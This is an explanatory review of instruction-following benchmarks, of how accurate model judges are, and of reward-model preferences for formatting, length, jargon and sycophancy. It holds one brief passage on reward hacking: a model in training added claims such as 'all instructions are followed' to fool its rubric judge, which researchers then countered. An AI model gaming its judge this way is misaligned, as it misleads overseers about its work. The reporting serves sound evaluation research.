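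AdvancedIF, which Meta released in late 2025, is a more demanding test than those of 2023 and 2024. Human experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and their rubrics, which have up to 20 criteria each. Some prompts contain at least six instructions in a single message. Others depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation, or on a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. OpenAI's o3-mini judges the answers. The table shows the percentage that met every criterion:

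| Model | Single message | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

Instructions from earlier turns were harder for every model, even though their rubrics were the shortest, averaging 6.1 criteria against 7.4 for single messages. System-prompt rubrics averaged 9.8 criteria, which could explain part of the lower scores there. Reasoning before answering helped some models. Claude 4 Sonnet's average fell to 58.2% when it reasoned little, but Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

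These percentages probably understate how well the models follow ordinary instructions, because the experts kept only prompts whose instructions a model had failed to follow.

### How often the reader is wrong

Rubrics cover more than checkers can, but any single verdict may be wrong, and two judges may give the same answers different scores. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three judges apply the same rubrics to the same answers from a small model. The model scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 80% with GPT-4o. That 25-point difference is larger than the 15 points between the best and worst models in the table above, so scores from tests with different judges are not comparable.

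The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. In a check of 100 answers, the FollowBench judge agreed with human experts 88% of the time about whether an answer satisfied all its constraints. When Jiang and colleagues instead used a standard prompt for rating overall quality from 0 to 10, and counted ratings above 5 as passes, agreement fell to 67%. Another cut-off might have done better, but the drop suggests that overall quality ratings are a poor measure of adherence.

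Judges often err by being too lenient. Xia and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on Mistral 7B's answers and found 16 errors, all of them passes for answers that broke the format. Mistral scored 46.9% on FoFo, and the researchers estimate its real score at 39.4% by reducing the original score by 16%. But 16 wrong passes in a random sample of 100 should lower it by 16 percentage points, to about 31%.

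Researchers have also built tests of the judges. LLMBar, from 2023, has 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other subtly departs from it, and the judge must choose between them. According to *IF-RewardBench*, recent judges are approaching the maximum score.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tried to use LLMBar to test a verifier and found that preference pairs are unreliable labels of compliance. The preferred answer may still break a constraint, and the rejected one may satisfy them all. For example, the earlier prompt asks for three sentences about leaves, without a list. A reader may prefer a four-sentence paragraph to ten bullet points because it is closer to the instruction, but neither complies. If two answers both have three sentences, a reader may prefer the one that mentions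 chlorophyll, although both comply.

Su and colleagues therefore built VIFBench, which labels each answer separately and records the constraints it breaks. It contains 820 answers to English writing tasks, 391 compliant and 429 faulty. A standard GPT-4.1 judge passed 347 of the faulty answers (81%) and rejected only two of the compliant ones. It had particular trouble with word counts, which it tended to estimate. With an optimised prompt, it passed only 41 faulty answers but rejected 173 compliant ones, so the same model can be too lenient or too strict depending on its instructions.

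*IF-RewardBench* tests whether judges can rank several answers to the same instruction. Human annotators marked whether each answer satisfied each constraint. The researchers ranked one answer above another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. They compared these rankings with the judges' using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of 22 judges, scored 0.61, and every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2. A new group of human readers scored 0.76.

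A checklist helped the judges here too. GLM-4.6, an open model, reached 0.42 when it checked the constraints one by one, but only 0.27 when it compared whole answers without the checklist.

The judges' main weakness was in noticing broken constraints. Gemini 3 Pro's F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.91 for identifying satisfied constraints and 0.68 for broken ones. The 0.91 is only modestly above the roughly 0.85 that a judge would score by always saying yes, because the answers satisfied about 75% of all constraints. Judges also did worse on answers from stronger models, so a judge that was adequate for one generation of models may not be adequate for the next.

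### Accuracy on a single criterion

RubricEval, a benchmark from Pan and colleagues, tests verdicts on individual criteria. The researchers took criteria from existing tests, including InfoBench, ComplexBench and AdvancedIF, and had four judges apply them to real answers. They discarded every criterion on which the judges agreed, and the judges reconsidered the rest separately. The 2,034 items on which the judges then agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models read the judges' arguments on the remaining items, and the 1,452 on which both models reached the same verdict became the hard set.

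The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied and on broken criteria. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

Newer judges did not always do better on the hard set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that labelled the set.

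These figures apply to disputed cases, and accuracy on ordinary criteria is higher. In a separate check against human labels, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. The benchmark's own labels matched human verdicts on 85% of a sample of 160, so even a perfect judge would lose points.

Judges were more accurate when they considered one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 scored 82% this way and 70% when it judged a whole checklist at once, giving reasons before its verdicts in both cases. RubricEval's design probably exaggerates this difference, because Pan and colleagues selected criteria on which judges had disagreed while working through whole checklists, and they took the labels for the easy set from verdicts on single criteria.

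When an answer must meet every criterion, a judge's small error rate on single criteria can become a large one on whole answers. With ten criteria per answer, a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of satisfied criteria would fail about 18% of perfect answers. Wrongly passing a criterion has less effect, because it changes the result only if the judge misses every broken criterion in the answer. He et al. report an F1 of 0.72 for o3-mini against human verdicts, so some of the failures in AdvancedIF, especially on its long system-prompt rubrics, may be the judge's mistakes.

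A model can also learn to exploit these mistakes. When He and colleagues used a rubric judge to reward a model during training, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. They trained a more accurate judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that break off early.

### Leaving the counting to code

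Since judges count badly and programs cannot judge tone, several tests use both. ComplexBench, for example, applies rules to lengths and keywords and leaves other questions to a model. Su and colleagues automated this division of labour in a verifier called NSVIF, which works on instructions it has not seen before:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that connects them.
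2. It sorts them into those that code can decide, such as a word count, and those that depend on meaning, such as tone.
3. It writes a Python checker for each constraint of the former sort and a short question for a model judge for each of the latter.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results into a verdict.

With GPT-4.1 as the language model, NSVIF wrongly rejected 18 of VIFBench's good answers and wrongly passed 23 faulty ones, compared with 347 for the plain judge. Much of the improvement came from the checkers. A version that kept the formula but had a model judge every constraint wrongly passed 81 answers and wrongly rejected 49.

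All 23 wrong passes occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the answer while copying it into the checker, and the altered text complied. The method also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, it did worse than a plain judge, partly because the model wrote code for constraints that depend on meaning. For instance, it checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

VIFBench suits this approach because code can check eight of its ten types of constraint. The other two are topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose because they are among the least subjective. In *IF-RewardBench*, judges were weakest, and furthest behind human readers, on style and on constraints that depend on a situation. This casts doubt on the high style scores in InfoBench and FollowBench, which came largely from GPT-4. The models may be good at adopting a tone, or GPT-4 may have missed most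 of their failures.

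## Tests that separate following an instruction from acting by habit

Even when a verdict is correct, the model may have passed out of habit. A model that never uses emoji will pass every check of "do not use emoji" without following the instruction. The same instruction is a real test for a model that uses emoji in most of its answers. For that model, it is an against-default constraint, which means it requires something different from what the model does without being told.

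Most tests report a single score that combines instructions that match a model's default behaviour with instructions that oppose it. Suppose a test has 100 instructions. Sixty match the default, and the model meets 95% of them, or 57. The other 40 oppose the default, and the model meets 70% of them, or 28. The overall score is 85%, a failure rate of 15%, but the model fails 30% of the instructions that require it to change its behaviour.

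If a share w of the rules agree with the default, and the model meets a fraction A of those and a fraction B of the rest, then

overall score = wA + (1 − w)B

overall score − B = w(A − B).

In the example, the overall score is 0.6 × 25 = 15 points above the score on against-default rules. This difference depends on the mix of rules as well as on the model. The same model would score 92.5% with 90 agreeable rules and 10 against-default rules, and 72.5% with 10 agreeable and 90 against-default.

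Subtracting the pass rate without an instruction from the pass rate with it would directly measure the instruction's effect. If a model avoids emoji in 99% of its answers unasked and in 100% when told to, the instruction adds one point. If it avoids bullet points in 20% of answers unasked and in 70% when told to, the instruction adds 50 points, even though the final score is lower. *DIAL* estimated the pass rate without instructions for IFEval, but the three tests below instead select constraints that oppose a default and report how often models satisfy them. They differ mainly in how they establish the default.

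### Reversed conventions: Inverse IFEval

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) had worked on supervised fine-tuning data and noticed that annotators aim for correct answers, clean spelling, commented code, and advice in tidy lists. For *Inverse IFEval*, they reversed these conventions to get eight types of instruction. Experts wrote the first questions of each type, language models generated many more, and experts reviewed the results. The final set has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

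One type of test requires code without comments. Another requires text with a set number of spelling mistakes, and a third gives ten easy questions and requires the model to get exactly five right. Other tests use flawed questions that the model should challenge. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their total output over 20 days. The correct answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519.

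The type called counter-conventional formatting has 82 items, the fewest of the eight. One item asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, with no numbered list, no bulleted list and no division into paragraphs. The table shows some of the scores for this type, out of 100:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 72.7 | 80.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.7 | 70.7 |
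| o3 (high reasoning) | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| Claude 4 Opus Thinking | 47.5 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 21.7 | 38.7 |

Of the 22 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, 15 scored below 50 in English. These are low scores for instructions that mostly require a model to leave something out.

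The formatting column may be mislabeled. The paper's overall scores are averages over all items, and they come out right only if the formatting column covers 99 English items and the column for code without comments covers 41. The stated counts are the other way round, so either the counts or the column headings seem to be swapped. If the headings are swapped, the scores above are for code without comments.

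Reasoning models, which the paper calls thinking models, generally did better. In English, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 57.9 on formatting, against 21.7 for the non-thinking version. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the scores were 31.3 and 16.0. Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to models' preference for common instructions, which thinking helps them overcome. The two versions of each Qwen model are separate releases, so differences in training may also have contributed. A cleaner comparison used a single Doubao model, whose overall score was higher with thinking switched on than off.

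Thinking did not always help. On the flawed questions in English, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 5.9, while the non-thinking version scored 34.8. Other models' scores also varied greatly by task type. In English, gpt-oss-120b ranked second on formatting but scored 32.6 on giving deliberately wrong answers, whereas o3-mini scored 62.0 on formatting and 93.9 on wrong answers. These differences make it hard to accept the paper's idea of one general ability to override training.

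Model judges scored all the answers. To check the judges, the researchers collected two answers to each question, with scores that human experts had verified. Their first judge was right 88% of the time. They then chose the most accurate judge model and prompt layout for each type of instruction and added fuller scoring guidance with examples, which raised accuracy to 98%. They appear to have used the same answers to improve and test the judges, so accuracy on new answers could be lower.

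Model rankings on Inverse IFEval differed considerably from those on IFEval. The non-thinking Qwen3-235B fell from 5th place to 15th, which would be expected if its IFEval score depended heavily on constraints that matched its habits. But Inverse IFEval is also harder in ways unrelated to habit. For example, one item asks for three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively, which requires careful counting even from a model with no habit of spelling correctly.

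A more basic limitation is that the researchers inferred the habits from training data rather than observing them in the models, so the physique question tests habit only in a model that would otherwise have used a list or several paragraphs. Zhang, Lei and colleagues also don't claim that their instructions are useful in practice. They compare the instructions to IQ test puzzles, which people rarely meet in daily life.

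### Withheld rules: Harness-IF

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) observed what coding agents do when a rule is absent. Coding agents are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and use other tools through software called a harness. An agent receives rules from several places, including its system prompt, the user's messages and project files such as CLAUDE.md, where a team records how it wants work done. A rule might forbid leftover cache files or require a short summary at the end.

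The method has four steps:

1. The researchers compiled a library of 642 rules, drawing on instruction files from public software projects.
2. They ran tasks with a rule withheld, using nine models, and recorded whether each model's behaviour already agreed with it. If at least five of the nine gave the same result, the rule received that label: with the default, against it, or neutral.
3. They ran 12 models three times each on 60 coding tasks with the rules in place. Each task carried 25 to 35 rules.
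4. They gave a separate verdict on every rule that the task had given the agent an opportunity to follow or break.

Two scores come from the same verdicts:

accuracy = rules passed / rules passed or failed

against-default accuracy = against-default rules passed / against-default rules passed or failed.

The paper calls the second score against-prior accuracy. Here are seven of the 12 models:

| Model | Accuracy | Against-default accuracy | Difference |
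|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |

Every model was less accurate on against-default rules than it was overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points (mean 5.8). Those rules account for about 52% of the verdicts, so they also pull down the overall accuracy. By the formula given earlier, a 5.8-point gap from overall accuracy means a gap of about 12 points from accuracy on the other rules.

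The ranking was nearly the same on both scores. Claude Opus 4.7 led on each, and three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Huang and colleagues call these swaps informative, but their uncertainty analysis could not distinguish any two neighbouring models on overall accuracy. The lower score on against-default rules is better established, because it held for every model when they kept only the cases in which all 12 models had a clear pass or fail.

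Of the 19,449 verdicts behind against-default accuracy, 44.1% concern rules labelled by observing the nine models in the withholding experiment, 46.5% concern rules labelled by curators, and 9.4% concern rules whose labels are of unknown origin. In a separate analysis of rules for which the observations survive, the mean difference between the two scores was 11.8 points. The curated labels therefore don't seem to be responsible for the difference, and they may have made it look smaller.

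Even an observed label describes what most of the nine models do, and an individual model may behave differently. If six of the nine write a long closing summary, a rule against long summaries counts as against-default for every model, including one that is already brief. Five of the 12 models in the main test were also among the nine. Their mean difference was 6.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the other seven, so the result does not depend on testing the same models that supplied the labels.

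The verdicts are a bigger source of uncertainty. GPT-5.2 made or helped to make about 87% of them. In an earlier check of a similar set-up, it agreed with human readers 69% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of the same cases, the two models agreed on 62% of those to which both gave a clear verdict, which is only slightly better than chance given how often each model passes a rule. Code alone decided the remaining 13% of verdicts in the main test, and there the mean difference was larger, at 13.1 points. An unreliable judge could change a model's absolute score substantially, but it is unlikely to have created the difference between the two groups of rules.

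### The model's own answer: ReFormBench

In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) established a separate default for each model on each question. They gathered 910 questions, removed any requests about format, and had ten models answer them. From the answers they compiled 66 formatting features, such as bullet lists, section headings and a closing invitation to ask for more. A constraint can require or forbid any of these features.

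The label for a constraint then depends on how the model answered that question without the constraint. If its answer contains a bullet list, a ban on bullet lists opposes its default and a requirement to use one agrees with it. For a model that answered the same question in plain paragraphs, the labels are reversed.

The test consists of 5,000 instructions, each adding three constraints to one of the questions. Many questions appear several times with different combinations of constraints, so the researchers can see whether a model that omits bullets once does so again when the other constraints change.

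The first of the two metrics, the three-constraint pass rate (TCPR), is the share of answers that satisfy all three constraints. It is calculated the same way as prompt-level accuracy on IFEval and does not account for defaults.

The other metric, the equal-weight multi-constraint correction rate (EMCR), counts only against-default constraints. It is stricter and takes more explaining. For each question, Gao and colleagues form groups of one, two or three against-default constraints. A group is eligible if its members appear together in at least one instruction and if, between them, they appear in at least two. It succeeds only if the model satisfies every member in every instruction that includes it. Then

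R_K = successful groups of size K / eligible groups of size K

EMCR = (R_1 + R_2 + R_3) / 3.

The paper illustrates this with a model whose unconstrained answer has a bullet list and a closing invitation but no headings. Three constraints therefore oppose its default: no bullets, use headings, and no closing invitation. They appear in three instructions, and constraints that agree with the default fill the empty places:

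| Instruction | No bullets | Use headings | No closing invitation | Other constraints | All three met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | none | yes |
| 2 | pass | fail | absent | 1 pass | no |
| 3 | pass | absent | absent | 2 passes | yes |

Two of the three answers satisfy everything, so TCPR is 66.7%. For EMCR, two of the groups of one are eligible. "No bullets" succeeds because it passes all three times, and "use headings" fails because of instruction 2. "No closing invitation" appears only once and isn't eligible, so R_1 is 1/2. All three pairs are eligible, but the two that include headings fail, so R_2 is 1/3. The group of all three also includes headings, so R_3 is 0. EMCR is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 0, which is 27.8%.

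In this example, the model satisfied five of the six against-default constraints it received (83%), but its single failure counted against four groups and brought EMCR down to 27.8%. A low EMCR can therefore mean that a model corrects its habits most of the time but not consistently. The difference between TCPR and EMCR does not measure the strength of habit, since EMCR would usually be lower even if defaults had no influence.

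The results for the ten models were:

| Model | TCPR | EMCR |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.8% | 60.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.8% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8% | 40.1% |

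EMCR runs from 34.0% to 64.7%. Even Kimi K3 succeeded with only half of the groups of three. The ranking changes little. The top five keep their order, Qwen3.6-27B overtakes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Qwen3.5-9B moves up from last place past Qwen3-235B. Each model has its own set of against-default constraints, so some of these differences may reflect what a model had to correct rather than how well it corrected it.

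Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B on each constraint separately, which shows the influence of habit more clearly. The model satisfied 91.3% of the constraints that agreed with its default and 86.8% of those that opposed it, a difference of 4.5 points. When it had to satisfy three at once, the rates fell to 87.3% and 84.1%. The model failed more often when a constraint opposed its default, but it still satisfied most of these constraints.

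A reminder prevents some of the failures. The researchers appended to every instruction for Qwen3.5-9B a general prompt to identify the constraints, plan the simplest structure that satisfied them, add nothing unrequested and check the result. TCPR rose from 52.8% to 65.2%, and EMCR from 40.3% to 46.1%. (The starting figures differ slightly from the table because this experiment corrected the judges' errors differently.) Like the results for thinking models on *Inverse IFEval*, this suggests that models often fall back on defaults because they attend too little to the instruction.

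Two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged every constraint. They agreed on 87.7% of the 150,000 verdicts in the main test. The researchers reviewed 6,654 of the 18,492 disagreements, sided with GPT-5.4 Mini in 94% of them, and used the results to estimate the rest. They did not review the verdicts the judges agreed on, so any mistakes both judges made remain in the scores.

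### How far the three tests agree

| Test | Whose default | Who judges | Selection of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse IFEval | conventions in training data | a model judge chosen for each type | expert review of instructions designed to be unusual |
| Harness-IF | the majority of nine models, or a curator's view | mostly GPT-5.2, partly code | 60 of 80 tasks, partly for difficulty and for separating models |
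| ReFormBench | the tested model's own answer | two model judges, with some human review | the instructions that the same ten models found easiest removed |

ReFormBench has the most precise definition of a default, but it relies on one unconstrained answer per question. A model that uses bullets half the time may happen to use them in that answer. A ban on bullets would then count as opposing its default, although the model would often have satisfied the ban unasked. Sampling several answers per question would replace the yes-or-no label with a frequency, which could serve as the pass rate without the instruction. Harness-IF has a similar problem because it treats a label based on five of nine models the same as a unanimous one.

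The absolute scores are hard to interpret because of how the test items were selected. Gao and colleagues ranked candidate instructions by how often the ten models satisfied them, discarded the easiest, and reported the same models' scores on the rest. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks partly by how well they separated the models. An EMCR of 64.7% or an against-default accuracy of 78.6% therefore does not estimate how often a user's request for a different format will succeed. Comparisons within a test are safer, since both groups of constraints went through the same selection.

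On that basis, habit makes a moderate difference in recent models. The difference was about 12 points per rule for the coding agents in Harness-IF and three to five points per constraint for the one model that Gao and colleagues tested this way. *Inverse IFEval* reports much lower formatting scores, but it tested older models and has no matching set of constraints that agree with the models' habits.

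Difficulty may explain part of even this difference. Models are less likely to do something unasked if it takes effort, such as running a full set of checks after every edit, and they are also more likely to fail at it when asked. A rule requiring such work would count as against-default in Harness-IF, but a model could break it without having a contrary habit. Requirements to add a feature raise the same problem in ReFormBench, since a model may have left a table out of its answer because the content doesn't suit one. Bans are better evidence because leaving out bullets or a closing invitation takes little skill, so a model that uses them after a clear instruction not to is probably acting by habit.

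### Where a default comes from

These tests show that habits exist, but not which stage of training caused them. A model might have picked up bulleted lists from web pages during its initial training, from the worked examples in supervised fine-tuning, or from preference training that favoured answers with lists. In each case, it would break a ban on bullets in the same way. Zhang, Lei and colleagues blame supervised fine-tuning, based on their experience with the data, but they did not compare models before and after that stage. Huang and colleagues state that their labels describe behaviour, not its cause. Finding the cause requires changing the training and observing the result.

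A default may also be deliberate. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest model spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, listed a section called "Use appropriate style", with default guidance on formatting and delivery that mentioned neat bullet points and concise code snippets. Every answer has some form, and most users do not specify one, so a model needs defaults. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) explained this need with the example of a request for code that gives no guidance on style.

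The same document allowed users and developers to override its default instructions explicitly. It also had a weaker class of instructions, called guidelines, that context alone could override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A model that uses bullets unasked may therefore be doing what its developer intended, but if it uses them after a user has forbidden them, it breaks both the user's instruction and the developer's policy. Against-default tests measure only the second case, so a low score is not evidence against the default itself.

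On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and drops much of the earlier detailed guidance on style. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, style should now depend more on users' preferences.

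However, published guidance does not reliably describe what models do. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released tests, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Its defaults at that time covered style and personality.

If models come to adapt their style to each user, their default style will be harder to measure. Someone who has asked for plain prose in previous conversations may get it without asking again, while a new user who types the same question gets a list. ReFormBench presents every question as a single message with no history, so its baseline is the format a new user would get.

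## Paired-answer experiments on reward models and judges

Researchers test whether a reward model could be the source of a habit such as bulleted lists by comparing its scores for two answers to the same prompt that differ in one surface feature. For a plain request to explain why leaves change colour, they could score the same three sentences once as a paragraph and once as a bulleted list. A model judge would instead read both versions and pick the better one. If the bulleted version keeps winning over many prompts, the bullets must be the reason, because the words are the same.

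In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) observed that human evaluators, as well as models, strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Comparing the average score of existing answers with lists to the average of those without is easier than running a paired experiment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lists. The answers with lists may also be longer or come from a better model, so the difference can be large even if lists have no effect on the reward model's scores.

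Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead have a language model rewrite each answer to add or remove one feature and change nothing else. The rewriter does change other things, however. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects spelling mistakes, whatever the instruction. The method therefore rewrites each answer twice, once to switch the feature and once to switch it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other:

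effect for one answer = R(rewrite with the feature) − R(rewrite without the feature)

Here R is the reward model's score, and the estimate is the average over all answers. GPT-4o corrects the spelling in both rewrites, so the correction cancels out.

The researchers tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6. The second, "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however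 many typos the researchers added, while the other estimates drifted away from zero.

The proof that errors cancel assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their influence on the score doesn't depend on the feature. Spelling corrections probably meet both conditions. It is less certain that list changes do, because a rewriter may drop words such as "because" and "however" when it turns prose into bullets, and restore them only when it turns bullets back into prose. That side effect depends on the direction, so it would remain in the estimate.

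On real reward models, the simple subtraction gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of how researchers measured it.

Deleting Markdown's formatting marks and leaving every word in place avoids rewriting errors. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs this way to locate the parts of a reward model that respond to formatting. They then tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right answers with wrong ones in different styles. On average, the models scored the right answer higher in 88% of cases when it had the richer formatting, 74% when the formatting was equal, and 46% when the wrong answer had the richer formatting. The reward model from Tülu 3 fell from 92% to 34%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

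### Five features, compared with human readers

A preference for formatted answers is not a fault if readers benefit from the formatting, so some studies also collect human judgments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues) tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and echoing their language) and vagueness (many broad statements with little detail). GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature, and rewrote it again to remove that feature. As in RATE, the two rewrites form the pair.

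Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, choosing one answer or declaring a tie, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three model judges: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used two measures:

skew = pairs where the version with the feature wins / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the model disagrees with the human majority / all pairs

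People have a skew too, and the two measures are related. Leaving ties aside, let a be the share of pairs where only the model chooses the version with the feature, and b the share where only the people do. Then

model's skew − people's skew = a − b

miscalibration = a + b.

A model can therefore have the same skew as people and still disagree with them often, if it likes the feature in different answers.

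The models chose the version with the feature in over 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between having a feature and being preferred, averaged over the five features, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. If each pair contributes both its answers, a correlation of r means that the version with the feature wins (1 + r)/2 of the time, which is 44% for people and 68% for the reward model.

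A reward model can differ from people without favouring a feature. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people did so in 33.7%. The models favoured longer answers only modestly, and much of the gap arose because people preferred shorter ones. This fits with the small length effects in RATE, which compares a reward model with a baseline of no preference rather than with human readers.

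### When people like lists too

The reward models and people both strongly favoured the more structured answer, and to the same extent. Structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features, at 12.6% for the reward models, compared with 40.6% for sycophancy. Because the two groups favoured structure equally often, their disagreements must split evenly. In about six pairs out of 100, only the reward model favoured the more structured answer, and in about another six, only people did.

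Measured against human preferences, these reward models had almost no bias towards lists. But people may themselves prefer lists when the content doesn't justify them, so a model's agreement with people doesn't show that its preference is justified. A numbered list helps someone follow a recipe, but it can also make a weak argument look better organised than it is, and a majority vote doesn't distinguish these cases.

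The result also makes the source of models' habits harder to identify, because a reward model can match average human taste and still train an assistant to use lists by default, including for users who would rather have prose. Skew does not account for what the prompt asked for, so it cannot show whether the same reward model would lower the score of a list the user had forbidden.

Using questions with a correct answer avoids arguments about taste. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems and collected, for each, a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. A sound reward model should score both correct answers above the wrong one equally often. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones had the opposite fault and scored the short wrong answer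 above the correct one more often when the correct one was padded. The researchers attribute this to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for length.

Reward models look more sycophantic when measured against correct answers than when compared with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models chose the agreeable answer less often than people did. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. A reward model that rarely prefers an agreeable tone may still prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake.

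### Imbalance in the training data, and a repair

All four reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were trained on the same collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500, the preferred answers tended to have more structure and more jargon than the rejected ones. In the rewritten pairs, however, people disliked jargon. The difference may arise because technical terms in ordinary answers tend to accompany technical knowledge, which the rewriting does not add. A reward model that learns to favor jargon would therefore do well on ordinary pairs but badly on the rewritten ones.

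The researchers tried to correct the imbalance with counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding training examples that break an unwanted association. They selected pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 new pairs. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. The changes, in percentage points, were:

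| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Only the falls in miscalibration for vagueness and jargon were statistically clear. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

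The repair pushed the reward models' preference for structure about ten points below people's, although the two had matched before. The method makes this likely because the feature appears only in the losing answer of every new pair, so a reward model learns to penalise lists rather than ignore them. A penalty makes sense for vagueness, which people rarely want, but not for lists, which many readers like.

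### Corrections without retraining

Other researchers leave the training alone and intervene when the reward model scores an answer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, call their method CIRM. It covers length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text, but not lists, and works as follows:

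1. Run the reward model on 500 examples, recording the activity of its neurons (the individual units in the network) and the amount of each feature in the answers.
2. For each feature, select the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with it.
3. When scoring new answers, hold those neurons at their median values.

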